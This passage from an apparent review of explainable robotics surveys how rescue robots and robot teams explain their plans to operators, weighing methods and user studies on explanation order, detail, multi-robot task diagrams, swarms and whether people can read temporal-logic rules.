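The robot can avoid some explanations by doing what the listener expects. Participants asked for an explanation considerably less often when the route was optimal on their own map. They still asked about a third of the time, which the researchers attribute partly to a scoring system that rewarded caution. The robot's own best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and required 2.5 corrections, compromise routes had an average cost of 8.5 and required one, and the expected routes had an average cost of 16 and required none. These averages come from partly different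 maps, so they show the trade-off only roughly.

### Putting the facts in order

A listener hears the facts in an explanation one at a time and may revise their expectations after each. Zhang and Zakershahrak illustrate this with two friends. Amy suggests going to an outlet shop. Monica tells her that the car is ready and that the rain will soon stop, and only then mentions that the shops are closed for a holiday. If Monica had started with the holiday, Amy could have switched straight away to visiting the park, and the car and the weather would have supported the new plan.

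In a progressive explanation, the robot chooses the order that keeps the listener's total effort low. One measure of effort is how much the listener's expected plan changes at each step:

total effort = sum of d(π_(i−1), π_i) over all steps

Here π_i is the plan the listener would expect after hearing fact i, and d measures how different two plans are. Suppose G2 reports its three discoveries in the order rubble, hole, door. The route the operator expects changes from the main corridor to the side corridor, then to the storeroom, and then back to the side corridor. If G2 mentions the door before the hole, the expected route changes only once.

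Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020), in *Order Matters*, had a program learn a suitable order from explanations that people gave to someone trapped in an office building. It matched 23 of 27 explanations from new scenarios. They then tested the effect on listeners in an imaginary damaged nuclear plant. Participants learned about dangerous locations one by one and had to work out the best way through:

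| Order of the warnings | Correct plans | Workload score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive | 26 of 27 | 42 |
| Random | 41 of 48 | 52 |
| By distance from the start | 8 of 12 | 58 |

The gap in accuracy between the progressive and random orders, one error in a group of 27 against seven in a group of 48, could easily be due to chance. The difference in workload was statistically significant, but the researchers used only 87 of 163 responses and excluded people who took more than four minutes. If a confusing order slowed people down, this time limit would have excluded some of the people most confused by the order.

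### How much detail?

Two explanations can contain the same reasons and still differ greatly in length. Sridharan and Meadows, in *Towards a Theory of Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, separate three settings that a robot can adjust:

| Setting | What it controls | Less detail for G1 | More detail for G1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | How finely the robot describes the world | "I left the east corridor." | "I left grid cell 14 of the east corridor." |
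| Specificity | How many considerations it includes | "My battery was low." | "My battery was low, no casualty was in view and the route was clear." |
| Verbosity | How fully it describes what it did | "I recharged." | "I turned round, drove to base and recharged." |

The robot starts from default settings or those of the previous exchange, and adjusts them when the user asks for a "more detailed" or "concise" answer. One of Sridharan and Meadows's simulated robots bakes biscuits, and its first account of the task names the colour, size and material of the containers it used. After two requests to be concise, the account shrinks to five sentences about preheating, mixing, scraping out the mixture, baking and putting the tray on the table. Sridharan and Meadows left tests with people to later work. The three settings show designers what to vary, but they don't determine the best starting point,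 and a busy operator may not want to ask for adjustments.

Another approach is to start with a general cause and add detail only until the listener understands. In *Are We On The Same Page?*, Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2020) return to the office building, where a power cut has locked a door and stopped the lift. The robot first reports the power cut, and it doesn't need to list the consequences if the person can work them out.

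They compared these hierarchical explanations with progressive ones and with explanations spread out while the robot carried out its plan. To check whether participants understood the robot, they made 3 of its 36 actions random, for participants to question. Participants questioned 3.2 actions on average with hierarchical explanations, 4.7 with explanations spread over the plan, and 7.2 with progressive ones. The hierarchical method also used an average of 4.3 explanations per scenario, while the others used at least 9, and participants reported the least mental demand with it. The comparison used 54 responses, and the paper does not give the number for each method. The hierarchical explanations were also both fewer and more general, so either difference could account for the result.

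### Starting with the most informative action

When someone asks what a robot is doing, the obvious answer is to list its planned actions in order. But the first few actions may be the same for many different goals. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, choose the actions that most help the listener identify the robot's actual goal and plan. They measure how informative a statement is by how far it raises the probability that the listener would give to the truth:

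information gain = log₂(probability after the statement) − log₂(probability before it)

Suppose the operator thinks G1 is equally likely to be going to recharge, to fetch equipment from base, to search the next floor or to help G2. "I will drive down the corridor" fits all four plans, so the probability the operator gives to recharging stays at 25 percent, a gain of 0 bits. "I will return to base" fits two plans and raises the probability to 50 percent, a gain of 1 bit. "I will recharge" fits only one and raises it to 100 percent, a gain of 2 bits. G1 should therefore mention recharging first, even though it is the final step.

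Persiani and Hellström asked 10 participants to guess what a warehouse robot would collect and which door it would leave by, and varied the order in which the robot described its planned actions. When the robot described the most informative actions first, participants guessed correctly 85 percent of the time after hearing about 20 percent of the plan, or roughly two actions. To do as well, they had to hear about half of the plan when the robot described the actions in reverse order, and nearly all of it when the robot described them from first to last. Reverse order did better than forward order because the last actions usually achieve the goal.

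The method is less helpful to an operator who already knows the robot's goal and wants to know why it chose a particular route. Naming more of G2's actions would never tell the operator about the rubble, so G2 has to report facts about the building, as in model reconciliation.

### When the robot has to guess what the operator knows

A serious weakness of most of these methods is that the robot has to guess the listener's model. Suppose G2 wrongly assumes that the operator has heard about the rubble. In its version of the operator's model, the side corridor already looks best, so the smallest correction is none, and G2 stays silent when the operator most needs an explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that such models are hard to acquire, and restricted their study to cases where the program had the listener's map. Choosing a route that the listener expects doesn't avoid the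 problem, since that requires the same model.

One approach is for the robot to consider several possibilities for what the listener believes. Persiani and Hellström's program assigns probabilities to the listener's possible beliefs about the robot's goals and surroundings, and updates them after each statement. However, it assumes that the listener otherwise has a model of the same form as the robot's and reasons about plans in the same way, which may not be true of a tired operator.

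The robot can also mention a fact when it is unsure whether the operator knows it. Suppose hearing about the rubble takes the operator 5 seconds, while not knowing about it would lead to 60 seconds of confusion. Mentioning it then saves time on average if the chance that the operator doesn't know is above 5 in 60, or about 8 percent. This threshold rises if the operator is busy with something urgent, and the robot must repeat the calculation for every fact, so the calculation does not justify reporting everything.

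Questions and feedback give the robot better evidence about what to explain. An operator who asks "Why didn't you take the main corridor?" reveals a belief that it was open, and G2 can correct that belief without modelling anything else the operator thinks. Requests for more or less detail help in the same way. But feedback arrives only after the robot has said or done something, and an operator who has misunderstood may see no reason to ask.

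In a rescue, G2 also has a record of part of the operator's model, since it stores the floor plan the operator started with and can log every change it sends. This makes map differences much easier to track than differences in priorities or in beliefs about what G2 can do. But the operator may not have noticed a change on the screen, so G2 should probably ask for confirmation of facts as important as a blocked exit.

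## How can the joint behaviour of a robot team be explained?

A fallen beam blocks the stairwell. G1 clears the rubble around it and then stands still. If the operator asks why, G1 can use its own goal tree to explain that its goal is to lift the beam and that it can't do this alone. The operator still doesn't know that G2 has gone to fetch a jack, or when it will be back, because that information is in G2's record.

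### What separate explanations leave out

An engineer could explain each robot separately, using the methods for single robots, and show the operator the explanations side by side. G1's summary would be "clear rubble, lift beam" and G2's would be "fetch jack, lift beam". The operator would have to notice that both summaries include lifting the beam, and then work out that a delay to G2 also delays G1.

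Separate summaries can also mislead the operator about the team even if each is right about its own robot. Suppose an engineer simulates 100 missions in which G1 and G2 each choose a wing to search:

| G1 searches | G2 searches | Missions |
|---|---|---|
| East wing | West wing | 40 |
| West wing | East wing | 40 |
| East wing | East wing | 20 |

Each robot goes east in 60 missions, so each summary gives "search the east wing" as the most likely course of action. An operator who reads both will expect no robot in the west wing and may send a person there. But both robots go east in only 20 missions, and a robot goes west in the other 80. Boggess and colleagues suspect this problem misled some of the people who tested their method against separate summaries.

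### A chart of which tasks come first

Their method is for decentralised teams, in which each robot has its own learned policy and acts only on what it observes. The robots share no clock, so nobody can simply merge their records into one timeline. The method summarises a mission as a Hasse diagram, a chart of which tasks must precede which. Suppose the three robots' records contain these tasks:

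- G1: clear rubble, lift beam
- G2: fetch jack, lift beam
- Drone: map roof

The program builds the diagram in four steps:

1. It reads each robot's completed tasks in order.
2. It draws a node for each task and labels it with the robots that did it. G1 and G2 lifted the beam together, so they share a node.
3. It draws an arrow from the start to each robot's first task, and from each task to the next one that the same robot did.
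4. It deletes redundant arrows. If arrows run from A to B and from B to C, a direct arrow from A to C adds nothing.

Here the result has five nodes, including the start, and three branches:

- Start → clear rubble (G1) → lift beam (G1 and G2)
- Start → fetch jack (G2) → lift beam (G1 and G2)
- Start → map roof (drone)

The first two branches meet at the beam, which shows the operator that lifting it has to wait for both robots. The diagram doesn't show whether G1 cleared the rubble before G2 fetched the jack, because no robot did both. It also doesn't show when the drone mapped the roof. Eight orders of the four tasks fit the diagram.

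### "Must" and "may"

The program can also answer questions from diagrams of many simulated missions. If the operator asks when G1 and G2 lift the beam, it finds the node for that task and follows the arrows. Clearing the rubble and fetching the jack lie on paths to the node, so they must have come earlier. No path connects the node to mapping the roof, so the program marks that task as uncertain. The calculation treats the task as done, to avoid missing a real requirement. The program then minimises the resulting formula, as Hayes and Shah's method does for one robot. If the short formula keeps all these conditions, the answer is: "For G1 and G2 to lift the beam, G1 and G2 must both take part, the rubble must be cleared and the jack must be fetched. Additionally, the roof may need to be mapped."

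The last sentence is unnecessary because the drone's survey has nothing to do with the beam. A programmer can remove it by listing in advance which tasks are relevant to which, but only if someone already knows that the roof doesn't matter.

The same "may" could also appear when one task really does depend on the other. Suppose G1 had waited for the drone's map before deciding that it was safe to work under the roof. The drone did not help with the beam, so the diagram would still have no arrow between the two tasks. The operator would read the same sentence in both cases and could not tell whether grounding the drone would delay the lift.

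The word "must" can also be too strong, as can rules taken from a single robot's log. If G1 always happened to photograph the stairwell before it went to the beam, the program could report the photograph as a requirement. The records behind these diagrams contain only what the robots did and observed and the rewards they received. They are good evidence of the order of the robots' actions but weaker evidence of the reasons for them, and so fall short of the decision logs that Winikoff and colleagues consider reliable.

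When asked what happens next, the program reports the tasks directly after a node as certain and all unconnected tasks as possible. For example, after clearing the rubble, the robots will lift the beam and may also fetch the jack or map the roof.

### Eight nodes against 534

Boggess and colleagues tested the method in four simulated worlds. For comparison, they adapted single-robot methods, drawing a separate graph of each robot's task sequences and merging each robot's answers into one list. The table shows the largest team in each world, and its last three columns count the conditions in answers to "when?" questions:

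| World | Robots, tasks | Nodes in one diagram | Nodes in separate graphs | "Must" conditions | "May" conditions | Conditions in merged list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9, 7 | 8 | 534 | 9 | 2 | 54 |
| Collecting food | 9, 9 | 10 | 723 | 13 | 11 | 104 |
| Warehouse | 4, 19 | 20 | 1,274 | 0 | 153 | 267 |
| Opening doors for each other | 7, 6 | 7 | 265 | 8 | 3 | 20 |

The comparison of node counts overstates the diagrams' advantage, because a diagram covers one mission while the separate graphs pool all the sequences from 100 missions. In the rescue world, all 100 missions produced different diagrams, which together have about 800 nodes. A single diagram's size also follows almost directly from the number of tasks, since in every row it has one node per task plus one for the start.

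The method stops being useful in the warehouse, where the four robots worked so independently that the program could not establish a single "must". An operator would learn little from a list of 153 things that may matter. All four worlds are also grids, in which most robots see only the neighbouring squares. The method assumes that robots finish a joint task at the same moment, but real logs may not record them doing so.

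Twenty people answered six questions with each type of summary, such as which robots could do a task and whether one task always came before another. They got 4.25 right on average with the new summaries and 3.1 with the separate graphs, a statistically significant difference. The program had converted the diagrams into tables of who did what and lists of ordering rules, and participants saw these for the three most frequent plans instead of the diagrams themselves. In the nine-robot rescue, where no two missions had the same diagram, three plans would cover only 3 of the 100 missions.

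In a second study, 21 people used the answers to "when?", "why not?" and "what next?" questions to predict what the robots would do. They did significantly better on all three types with answers that used "must" and "may" than with the merged list, and rated the new answers higher on all seven scales, including understanding and trust. But some of the test questions asked what *could* happen next, and the merged list had no "may" category, so part of the gap arose because the merged list lacked information people needed to answer.

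### Earlier methods for centrally controlled teams

The method grew out of work on centralised teams, in which one policy receives every robot's observations and chooses all their actions. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) built a simplified model of such a policy from simulated missions. Each state in the model records yes-or-no facts about the whole team. They counted how often one state led to another and gave each step a length of −log(probability), so the shortest route through the model is the most probable one. A chart shows that route, with a row for each robot and a column for each stage.

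Because the route covers the whole team, it avoids combining courses that rarely occur together, but it can still be unrepresentative. In the two-wings example, the chart would show one of the two ways to split up, and each happens in only 40 percent of missions.

In a study with 116 people, participants correctly answered an average of 1.8 of 2 questions with the chart and 0.9 with an animation of the same route. The researchers also extended Hayes and Shah's questions to teams by having the program consider only the robots and facts relevant to a task. Without this filter, the explanation of when a drone rescues a victim included fires and obstacles but left out the ground robot that had to help. Participants correctly answered an average of 5.2 of 6 questions with the filter and 2.3 without it. With the filter, the program answered questions about 19 warehouse robots in under four seconds,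 while the unfiltered version had not finished its "when?" and "why not?" answers after an hour.

In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023) allowed the operator to propose a different order of tasks. In one example, the operator asks why the plan isn't for robots I and II to remove an obstacle first, then for robot I to rescue a victim alone and robots II and III to fight a fire. The program searches its model for any possible course of the mission that fits the proposal. If it finds none, it runs more simulations from the states that come closest, in case the model has missed something. If it still finds none, it explains the first failure, corrects it in the proposal and checks again. In this example, it reports that the robots must fight the fire before removing the obstacle, and that robot I needs robot III's help with the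 victim.

Eighty-eight people used such explanations to judge whether a new plan would work. They answered an average of 3.1 of 4 questions correctly, compared with 0.6 using an adapted single-robot method. That method reported only the first failure and sometimes missed the need for cooperation, so some of its explanations left out a fact participants needed.

### Decision trees that fit together

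All these explanations are post hoc, because the robots run on neural networks. A team could instead run on decision trees, as a single robot can. An engineer could use VIPER to fit a tree to each robot's trained network separately, but small trees cannot copy everything the networks do. If each tree leaves out different details, the robots may stop working well together.

*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) grows the trees jointly. The program adds one level to each robot's tree in turn. Before each addition, it predicts what the teammates' finished trees will do and discards training examples in which too few teammates would act correctly. This would avoid using G1's few branches on situations that G2's tree would get wrong anyway. Like VIPER, the program gives more weight to states where a mistake would have worse consequences, but it averages those consequences over what the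 other robots might do.

The benefit of joint training was clearest in a game in which two defenders guard two targets from an attacker who doesn't know which is real. To succeed, the defenders have to cover both. When the program fitted their trees separately, both defenders mostly attended to the real target, which left the other open and could reveal which was real. With joint training, each defender mostly attended to a different target. Against a range of opponents, defenders with separately fitted trees succeeded in 33 percent of games, and joint training raised this by 44 percentage points.

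A person reading the jointly trained trees could see this division of labour. The trees performed moderately worse than the networks. When a single agent switched from its network to a tree of up to six levels, it kept at least 75 percent of the original performance in most settings. But a six-level tree can have 64 leaves, and an operator would need to read a tree for each robot and work out how the trees interact. Milani and colleagues' experiments measured how well the trees performed, but not whether anyone could use them to predict the team's behaviour.

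### Why this robot and not that one?

A Hasse diagram shows that G2 fetched the jack, but not why G2 did it instead of G1. If a planner assigned the tasks, a program can explain the choice by working out what would have happened under a different assignment. *CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that lets the operator propose another assignment, then recalculates the schedule and routes. If the proposal is impossible, the program reports why. If it is possible, the program reports what each robot can do and which times would change by more than about 10 percent.

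Suppose clearing the rubble takes 10 minutes, fetching the jack takes 8 and lifting the beam takes 5. With G1 and G2 working in parallel, the beam is up after 15 minutes. The operator could ask about two alternatives:

- "Why isn't the drone fetching the jack?" The drone cannot carry that much weight.
- "Why isn't G1 fetching the jack?" G1 could carry it, but would have to do both jobs in turn, so lifting the beam would finish after 23 minutes.

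The second reason is about the team's schedule. G1 may carry jacks just as well as G2, and a description of either robot alone would not explain the choice.

Schneider and colleagues mention two earlier programs that answer similar questions. One, called CMAoE, changes the plan as little as possible to satisfy the operator's request and shows the differences in a table. Another, AITA, argues that some member of the team would reject the operator's alternative. Both assume that the original plan is optimal. Schneider and colleagues allow for the possibility that someone gave the planner wrong information, and in that case an explanation can expose the mistake. In one of their examples, an operator asks about sending a dump truck instead of an ambulance to clear debris. The program replies that the mission would take 63.4 minutes instead of 45.55, and that the ambulance drives at 40 metres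 per second. The true figure is 8, so the plan looks good only because of a wrong entry. (The program describes the delay as 32 percent more time, although it is 39 percent.)

In a test of the new explanations, 22 people checked plans for four emergency vehicles and seven tasks. Four of the six plans were based on five wrong entries each. Participants corrected 63 percent of the errors with the new explanations and 30 percent with CMAoE's tables. CMAoE was at a disadvantage because it returned only an error message when the proposed assignment was impossible.

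The explanations did not help people decide when a plan was ready. At the end, participants correctly judged whether errors remained in only 18 percent of cases with the new explanations and 23 percent with the tables. Errors remained in three-quarters of the cases with the new explanations, so many participants evidently approved plans that were still wrong. Each answer concerned only one alternative, so an operator who never asks about the ambulance will not see its speed.

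The same questions are harder to answer for a team with learned policies. An engineer could force G1 to fetch the jack in a simulation, but that situation may never have occurred in G2's training, so the result might show only how badly G2 handles unfamiliar ones.

### When no robot holds the plan

In a swarm, each robot follows local rules and reacts to its neighbours, and the group's behaviour emerges from these interactions. Explaining every robot's rules in full may therefore not explain what the swarm did.

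Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023), in *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, asked 26 swarm experts what a swarm should be able to explain. The experts read about drones looking for survivors after a hurricane and considered cases where the swarm suddenly stopped or failed to find all the casualties. They suggested possible explanations and the questions they would ask to find the fault. Agreement among the robots came up most often, in 24 of 100 coded explanations and 18 of 57 questions. Routes came second, and communication third among the explanations. One expert wanted to know how many robots had detected the casualties, and another wanted to know which features of a casualty the robots agreed on.

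An explanation of a robot team's decision should distinguish how many robots agree from how many made their own observations. Suppose 31 of 40 drones agree that a field is empty, but only 3 of them flew over it and the other 28 adopted their opinion from neighbours. The agreement then rests on the evidence of 3 drones. An explanation that reports only the level of agreement would be true but could make the operator far too confident.

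The survey shows what experts would look for, but not which explanations help. The failures were invented, so no one could check the suggested causes, and the participants were mostly researchers rather than operators. The participants also doubted that good explanations would be easy to produce. The number of possible causes grows quickly with the size of the swarm, and reading about them takes time in an emergency.

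Some researchers have tried to reduce how much people have to read. According to Naiseh and colleagues, Mualla and his colleagues compared no explanations, detailed explanations from every robot and a filtered selection. People preferred the filtered selection, which also led to more trust and understanding. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), which tested displays for several drones, found that grouping related information and pairing each event with the action it triggered were effective. For the rescue team, one line reading "Smoke in the east wing: four drones moved back" could replace four separate messages.

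People's preference for an explanation is weak evidence that it improves a team's work. *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (Miyauchi, Groß and Chen, 2026) found that a robot team's perceived warmth and competence predicted people's preferences better than its task performance did. The study did not examine explanations, but people might similarly prefer a swarm that explains itself pleasantly, even if it performs no better.

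The experts pointed out that poor communication can leave an explanation behind the swarm's current state, and one suggested withholding the explanation in such cases. Robots can also disagree. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of teams of humanoid robots, notes that researchers have not specified how to reconcile conflicting estimates when two robots track the same person. It recommends that robots label the information they share about people with its source, scope, uncertainty and period of validity. The same labels would help in the stairwell. When G1 and G2 disagree, it is risky for the operator to act on "The corridor is clear". A message such as "G1's camera showed the corridor clear six minutes ago, and G2's scanner shows it blocked now" would give the operator a good idea of which report to believe.

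## Do people understand the rules and goal trees they are shown?

A short, faithful rule for when G1 returns to base helps the operator only if the operator understands it correctly. Researchers test understanding by asking people to predict what a robot will do, find its faults, or match descriptions to its behaviour. People do well at some of these tasks and badly at others, and the task seems to affect their performance more than whether they see a sentence, a tree or a formula.

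### Applying a rule to one situation

Hayes and Shah demonstrated their log summaries without users, but Shah later helped to test such summaries on people. Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, used the same method to produce rules for simulated agents in highway driving, emergency triage and a hand game called chopsticks. Each of 25 participants answered 60 questions, in which they saw a situation and a rule and decided whether the agent would take a certain action. Some agents had deliberately odd rules, such as merging left when a vehicle was on the left, so participants had to read the rule rather than rely on common sense.

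Participants answered 92.6 percent of the questions correctly and took 32.5 seconds on average. That accuracy is good, but for an operator who looks after five robots, the time is about a quarter of a 2-minute visit.

Hayes and Shah's sentences list alternatives, each of which is a set of conditions that must all hold. Engineers call this disjunctive normal form and often assume that it is the easiest form to read. Conjunctive normal form instead lists requirements, each of which can be met in several ways. Booth and colleagues compared these and several other equivalent forms and found that neither structure had a significant effect on accuracy, speed or confidence. Engineers therefore don't need to convert rules from one to the other.

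The length of a rule affected how long people took and how confident they were, but not how often they were right. This result covers only rules that people were willing to read, because the researchers dropped two of the longest forms after participants in pilot tests would not work through them. Each question also involved only one rule. In a list like G1's, the robot obeys the first line that applies, so the operator must also rule out the earlier lines and has more chances to make a mistake.

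### Why a shorter rule can be harder

Suppose G1 enters a room unless its battery is low, the door is blocked or there is smoke inside. An engineer could present this in two equivalent forms:

- "I enter a room when none of these is true: the battery is low, the door is blocked, there is smoke inside."
- "I enter a room when all of these are true: the battery is not low, the door is not blocked, there is no smoke inside."

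If B, D and S stand for the three problems, the "none of" form is ¬(B ∨ D ∨ S), which has six symbols without the brackets, and the "all of" form is ¬B ∧ ¬D ∧ ¬S, which has eight. A program that minimises length would choose "none of". But when G1 reaches a room it can enter, an operator reading that form finds three false statements and has to turn them into a yes. An operator reading the longer form finds three true statements, so the answer is yes.

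Booth and colleagues found that applying "not" to a whole group of conditions reduced participants' accuracy. The statistical evidence is weak, since the p-value was 0.046 and this was one of 24 such tests. The participants' own reports are more convincing, as 23 of the 25 named "none of" as particularly hard. An operator who used a "none of" list every day might come to treat it as a checklist of faults, and the drop in accuracy could then disappear.

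The subject of the rules also affected how hard they were. Seventeen participants found the hand game hardest, and some blamed the arithmetic. Rules that test a weighted sum of battery level and distance are short, but an operator would have to do even more arithmetic to follow them.

### Checking everything a rule allows

It is much harder to judge whether a set of rules will keep a robot out of trouble in every case. Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, which adds terms like "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Signal temporal logic also has time limits and measured quantities. An engineer might use it to give G1 three requirements for the next 30 minutes:

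1. At every moment, G1 is at least 1 metre from the stairwell.
2. At some moment, G1 is in the room.
3. At some moment, G1 is at base.

The operator wants G1 to visit the room and come back, and can easily imagine G1 doing so within these rules. But G1 starts at base, so it meets the third requirement before it moves. It could then drive into the room and stay there until its battery ran out.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, gave 62 people this type of problem. The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. A blue team had to avoid red players, who did not move, and bring a flag home. Participants saw a starting position and a specification, meaning a set of requirements like G1's, and judged whether every plan that met it would win. They could answer that it was valid, that no plan could meet it, or that some plan could meet it and still lose. Each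 person judged 30 cases, which appeared in three formats:

- The raw formula. G1's third requirement would be F[0,30](at base), where F stands for "finally".
- English text, with each condition on its own line and nested conditions indented.
- A decision tree with the conditions as its nodes.

Participants answered correctly 45 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing at random among the three answers would give 33 percent, but because half of the specifications were valid, always answering "valid" would give about 50 percent.

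The format made no significant difference to accuracy, and the paper doesn't report the average for each format. Participants slightly preferred the text. Unfamiliar symbols cannot have been the whole problem, because the text version had none.

People who were more familiar with formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses such logics, tended to score a little higher (a correlation of 0.28), but scores varied widely even among the 13 who knew the subject well. These 13 were also very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, although a moderate difference could go undetected in such a small group. The other 49 were only very slightly more confident when they were right, so their confidence was also a poor guide to whether their answers were correct.

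Participants judged valid specifications correctly more often than not, but usually missed the fault in those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. An operator who checked G1's three requirements this way would approve them.

Researchers rarely checked whether people could use temporal logic. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that presented it as understandable to people, but none had tested that claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

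### Making people work through examples

If people approve a specification because they have imagined only one plan, making them produce several might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried this with 55 people and a simpler game, in which one player had to reach a target within 30 steps without going near an opponent. Two of the groups had to draw three routes that met the specification and won before answering "valid", or one that met it and lost before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, a program also checked whether each route met the specification.

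| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, no checks | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with checks | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, though the drawing groups took about twice as long. Scores were higher than in the 2023 experiment, but participants now had only two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The averages also leave out eight people who the researchers judged had given up.

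The routes partly explain why drawing them helped so little. When a specification was faulty, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn routes that met it. They understood the requirements well enough to find three winning routes, but then concluded that there were no losing ones. One participant took a better approach and imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. An operator could similarly ask how G1 might obey every rule and still fail, and would soon think of G1 sitting in the room with a flat battery.

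Hurley and colleagues suggest that a program could search for such borderline cases and show them to the person. The person would then answer questions about single plans, which people seem to handle better than a question about every possible plan. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) goes further and doesn't require the person to read a formula at all. Instead, the person labels example runs as acceptable or not, and sometimes answers a question in ordinary language. The program can start with millions of candidate formulas, and each label eliminates those inconsistent with it. A wrong label could therefore eliminate the correct formula, for example if a tired operator accepts a bad run.

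### Asking to see the behaviour

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) also hides temporal logic from the user, but uses it to search recordings of a robot or other agent. The user chooses from drop-down menus a starting situation, an ending situation and a condition on what happens in between. The program turns these choices into a formula and returns matching video clips. The version for a simulated car on a motorway allows 30,000 different queries.

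An operator could use such a system to test an explanation. Suppose G1 reports that it turned back because its battery was low, but the operator suspects the dark corridor was the reason. The operator could ask for clips that start in a dark corridor with a good battery and end at base. Even one such clip would show that G1 sometimes returns when its battery is good. Finding none would be weaker evidence, because G1 may never have entered a dark corridor with a good battery. The operator could run this search only if someone had added "dark corridor" to the menu.

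Forty people recruited online, with no training in logic, tried the car version after about ten minutes of instruction. They matched clips to queries, descriptions to queries and queries to descriptions, with four options each time. About 90 percent of participants chose correctly on four of the six questions, and they did better than chance on all six. About 90 percent of the errors came from confusing positions, such as "behind" and "in front of", or from misunderstanding the condition on the middle of the clip. These results are far better than those of the capture-the-flag experiment, but the menus may explain little of the difference, because participants here only had to recognise a match, not check every possible behaviour.

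A second study tested whether people could identify what triggered a fault. The researchers programmed a car to drive normally until it was in the second lane and above another car on the screen, and then to try to crash. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning watched two clips of the fault and suggested what triggered it. Eight then investigated with ASQ-IT, and five with a fixed series of clips that the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm had picked as important. An exact answer earned 3 points, a list of guesses that included the exact trigger earned 2, and a partly correct answer earned 1.

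| Result | ASQ-IT | Fixed clips |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before investigating | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score afterwards | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| People who ended with the exact trigger | 4 of 8 | 1 of 5 |

The group with ASQ-IT improved and watched fewer clips, an average of 30 compared with 47 for the group with fixed clips. But the scoring exaggerates the contrast between the groups. The final answer had to be a single guess, so nobody could keep a score of 2, which three of the five people with fixed clips had at the start. With so few people, the difference in exact answers could also be due to chance.

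How people worked is more informative. Three of the people with fixed clips guessed the exact trigger but then dropped it for a vaguer one, and several complained that they couldn't find clips to test their ideas. Those with ASQ-IT could look for clips that would prove them wrong. One asked for clips with the car above another vehicle in any lane, then for clips with the car in the second lane, and found that the trigger required both conditions. An author of the paper sat with each participant and encouraged them to think aloud, which may have made everyone more methodical than they would be alone.

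### Watching the goal tree live

A robot can also show people which part of its goal tree is active as it works. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2016), in *Why is my robot behaving like that?*, proposed displaying the tree as a diagram in which each element blinks when the robot uses it. The operator would see "keep enough charge" and "return to base" blink as G1 turned round. A developer could trace an action to the sensor reading that triggered it.

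ABOD3 is a live display of this type. In *Improving robot transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) tested it in two experiments with people who knew nothing about the robot. Participants watched a video of the robot online in one experiment and watched the robot directly in the other. In both, people who could see the display understood the robot's behaviour substantially better than those who saw only the robot.

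The other observers had no explanation, so this is good evidence that a live tree is better than nothing, but not that it is better than a sentence. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had a robot announce its choices aloud instead, and in their first experiments understanding improved about as much as with the visual display. Perhaps people mainly need to know what the robot is trying to do, and the medium matters less.

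However, Theodorou and colleagues point out that a robot of this type can call on elements of its plan thousands of times a minute, so it could say only a small fraction of them aloud. Three robots talking at once would also be hard to follow. For teams, they suggest a high-level overview, with details of each robot for those who need them. The overview could even show all the robots as one, using averages. An average could hide that G1 is stuck while G2 and the drone are making good progress, so the rescue operator would at least need a separate warning for each robot.

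A live display also only helps someone who is looking at it. If G1 turns around while the operator is watching G2, the operator needs a record of what lit up and when.

### Choosing a format

Direct comparisons of formats come mostly from outside robotics, and their results conflict. Booth and colleagues report that Johan Huysmans and his colleagues found that 51 non-experts understood decision tables better than trees or rules when judging credit applications, while two studies of experts favoured trees over rules. The studies also measured understanding differently. One study of experts measured only accuracy, while the other asked people how understandable they found the model.

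The evidence supports answering a question about one decision with a plain sentence that avoids "none of" and double negatives. It is unclear whether people would read a decision tree more accurately. The study of experts that measured accuracy favoured trees over rules, but the format made no significant difference in the capture-the-flag experiment. A tree might still suit an engineer who wants to see the alternatives. While G1 is moving, it is worth displaying its current goal and hiding the lower levels of the goal tree until the operator asks for them.

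When the operator has to approve a whole rule set before a mission, no format is good enough alone. The operator should also see runs in which G1 obeys the rules but fails or nearly fails, and be able to search for more. This takes longer than reading a page of rules, but it can be done before a rescue begins.

### Students, online participants and trained operators

Most of the people in these experiments were students, online workers or members of the public, with less than an hour's experience with the simulated robot. A trained operator would know G1's usual behavior and its sensors. Some of the errors should fade with practice. Several ASQ-IT participants who struggled with simple questions later answered harder ones. Training can also correct mistakes such as confusing "behind" with "in front of".

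The tendency to approve faulty rules seems harder to correct. Siu and colleagues describe earlier work by Rick Vinter and others, in which computer scientists trained in the specification language Z also reasoned by everyday shortcuts, especially when the formulas referred to real things. Short courses taught people to read the language but not to interpret it correctly, and years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. This is a problem for anyone designing explanations, because familiar predicates such as "the battery is low" make a rule readable but may also lead an operator to assume the robot will do what seems sensible.

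Experience with G1 could make this worse, because an operator who has seen a hundred good missions has reason to expect that the next rule set is fine. Even the 93 percent accuracy on single rules may be optimistic, because the participants had nothing else to do, whereas the operator has other robots to watch and casualties to worry about.

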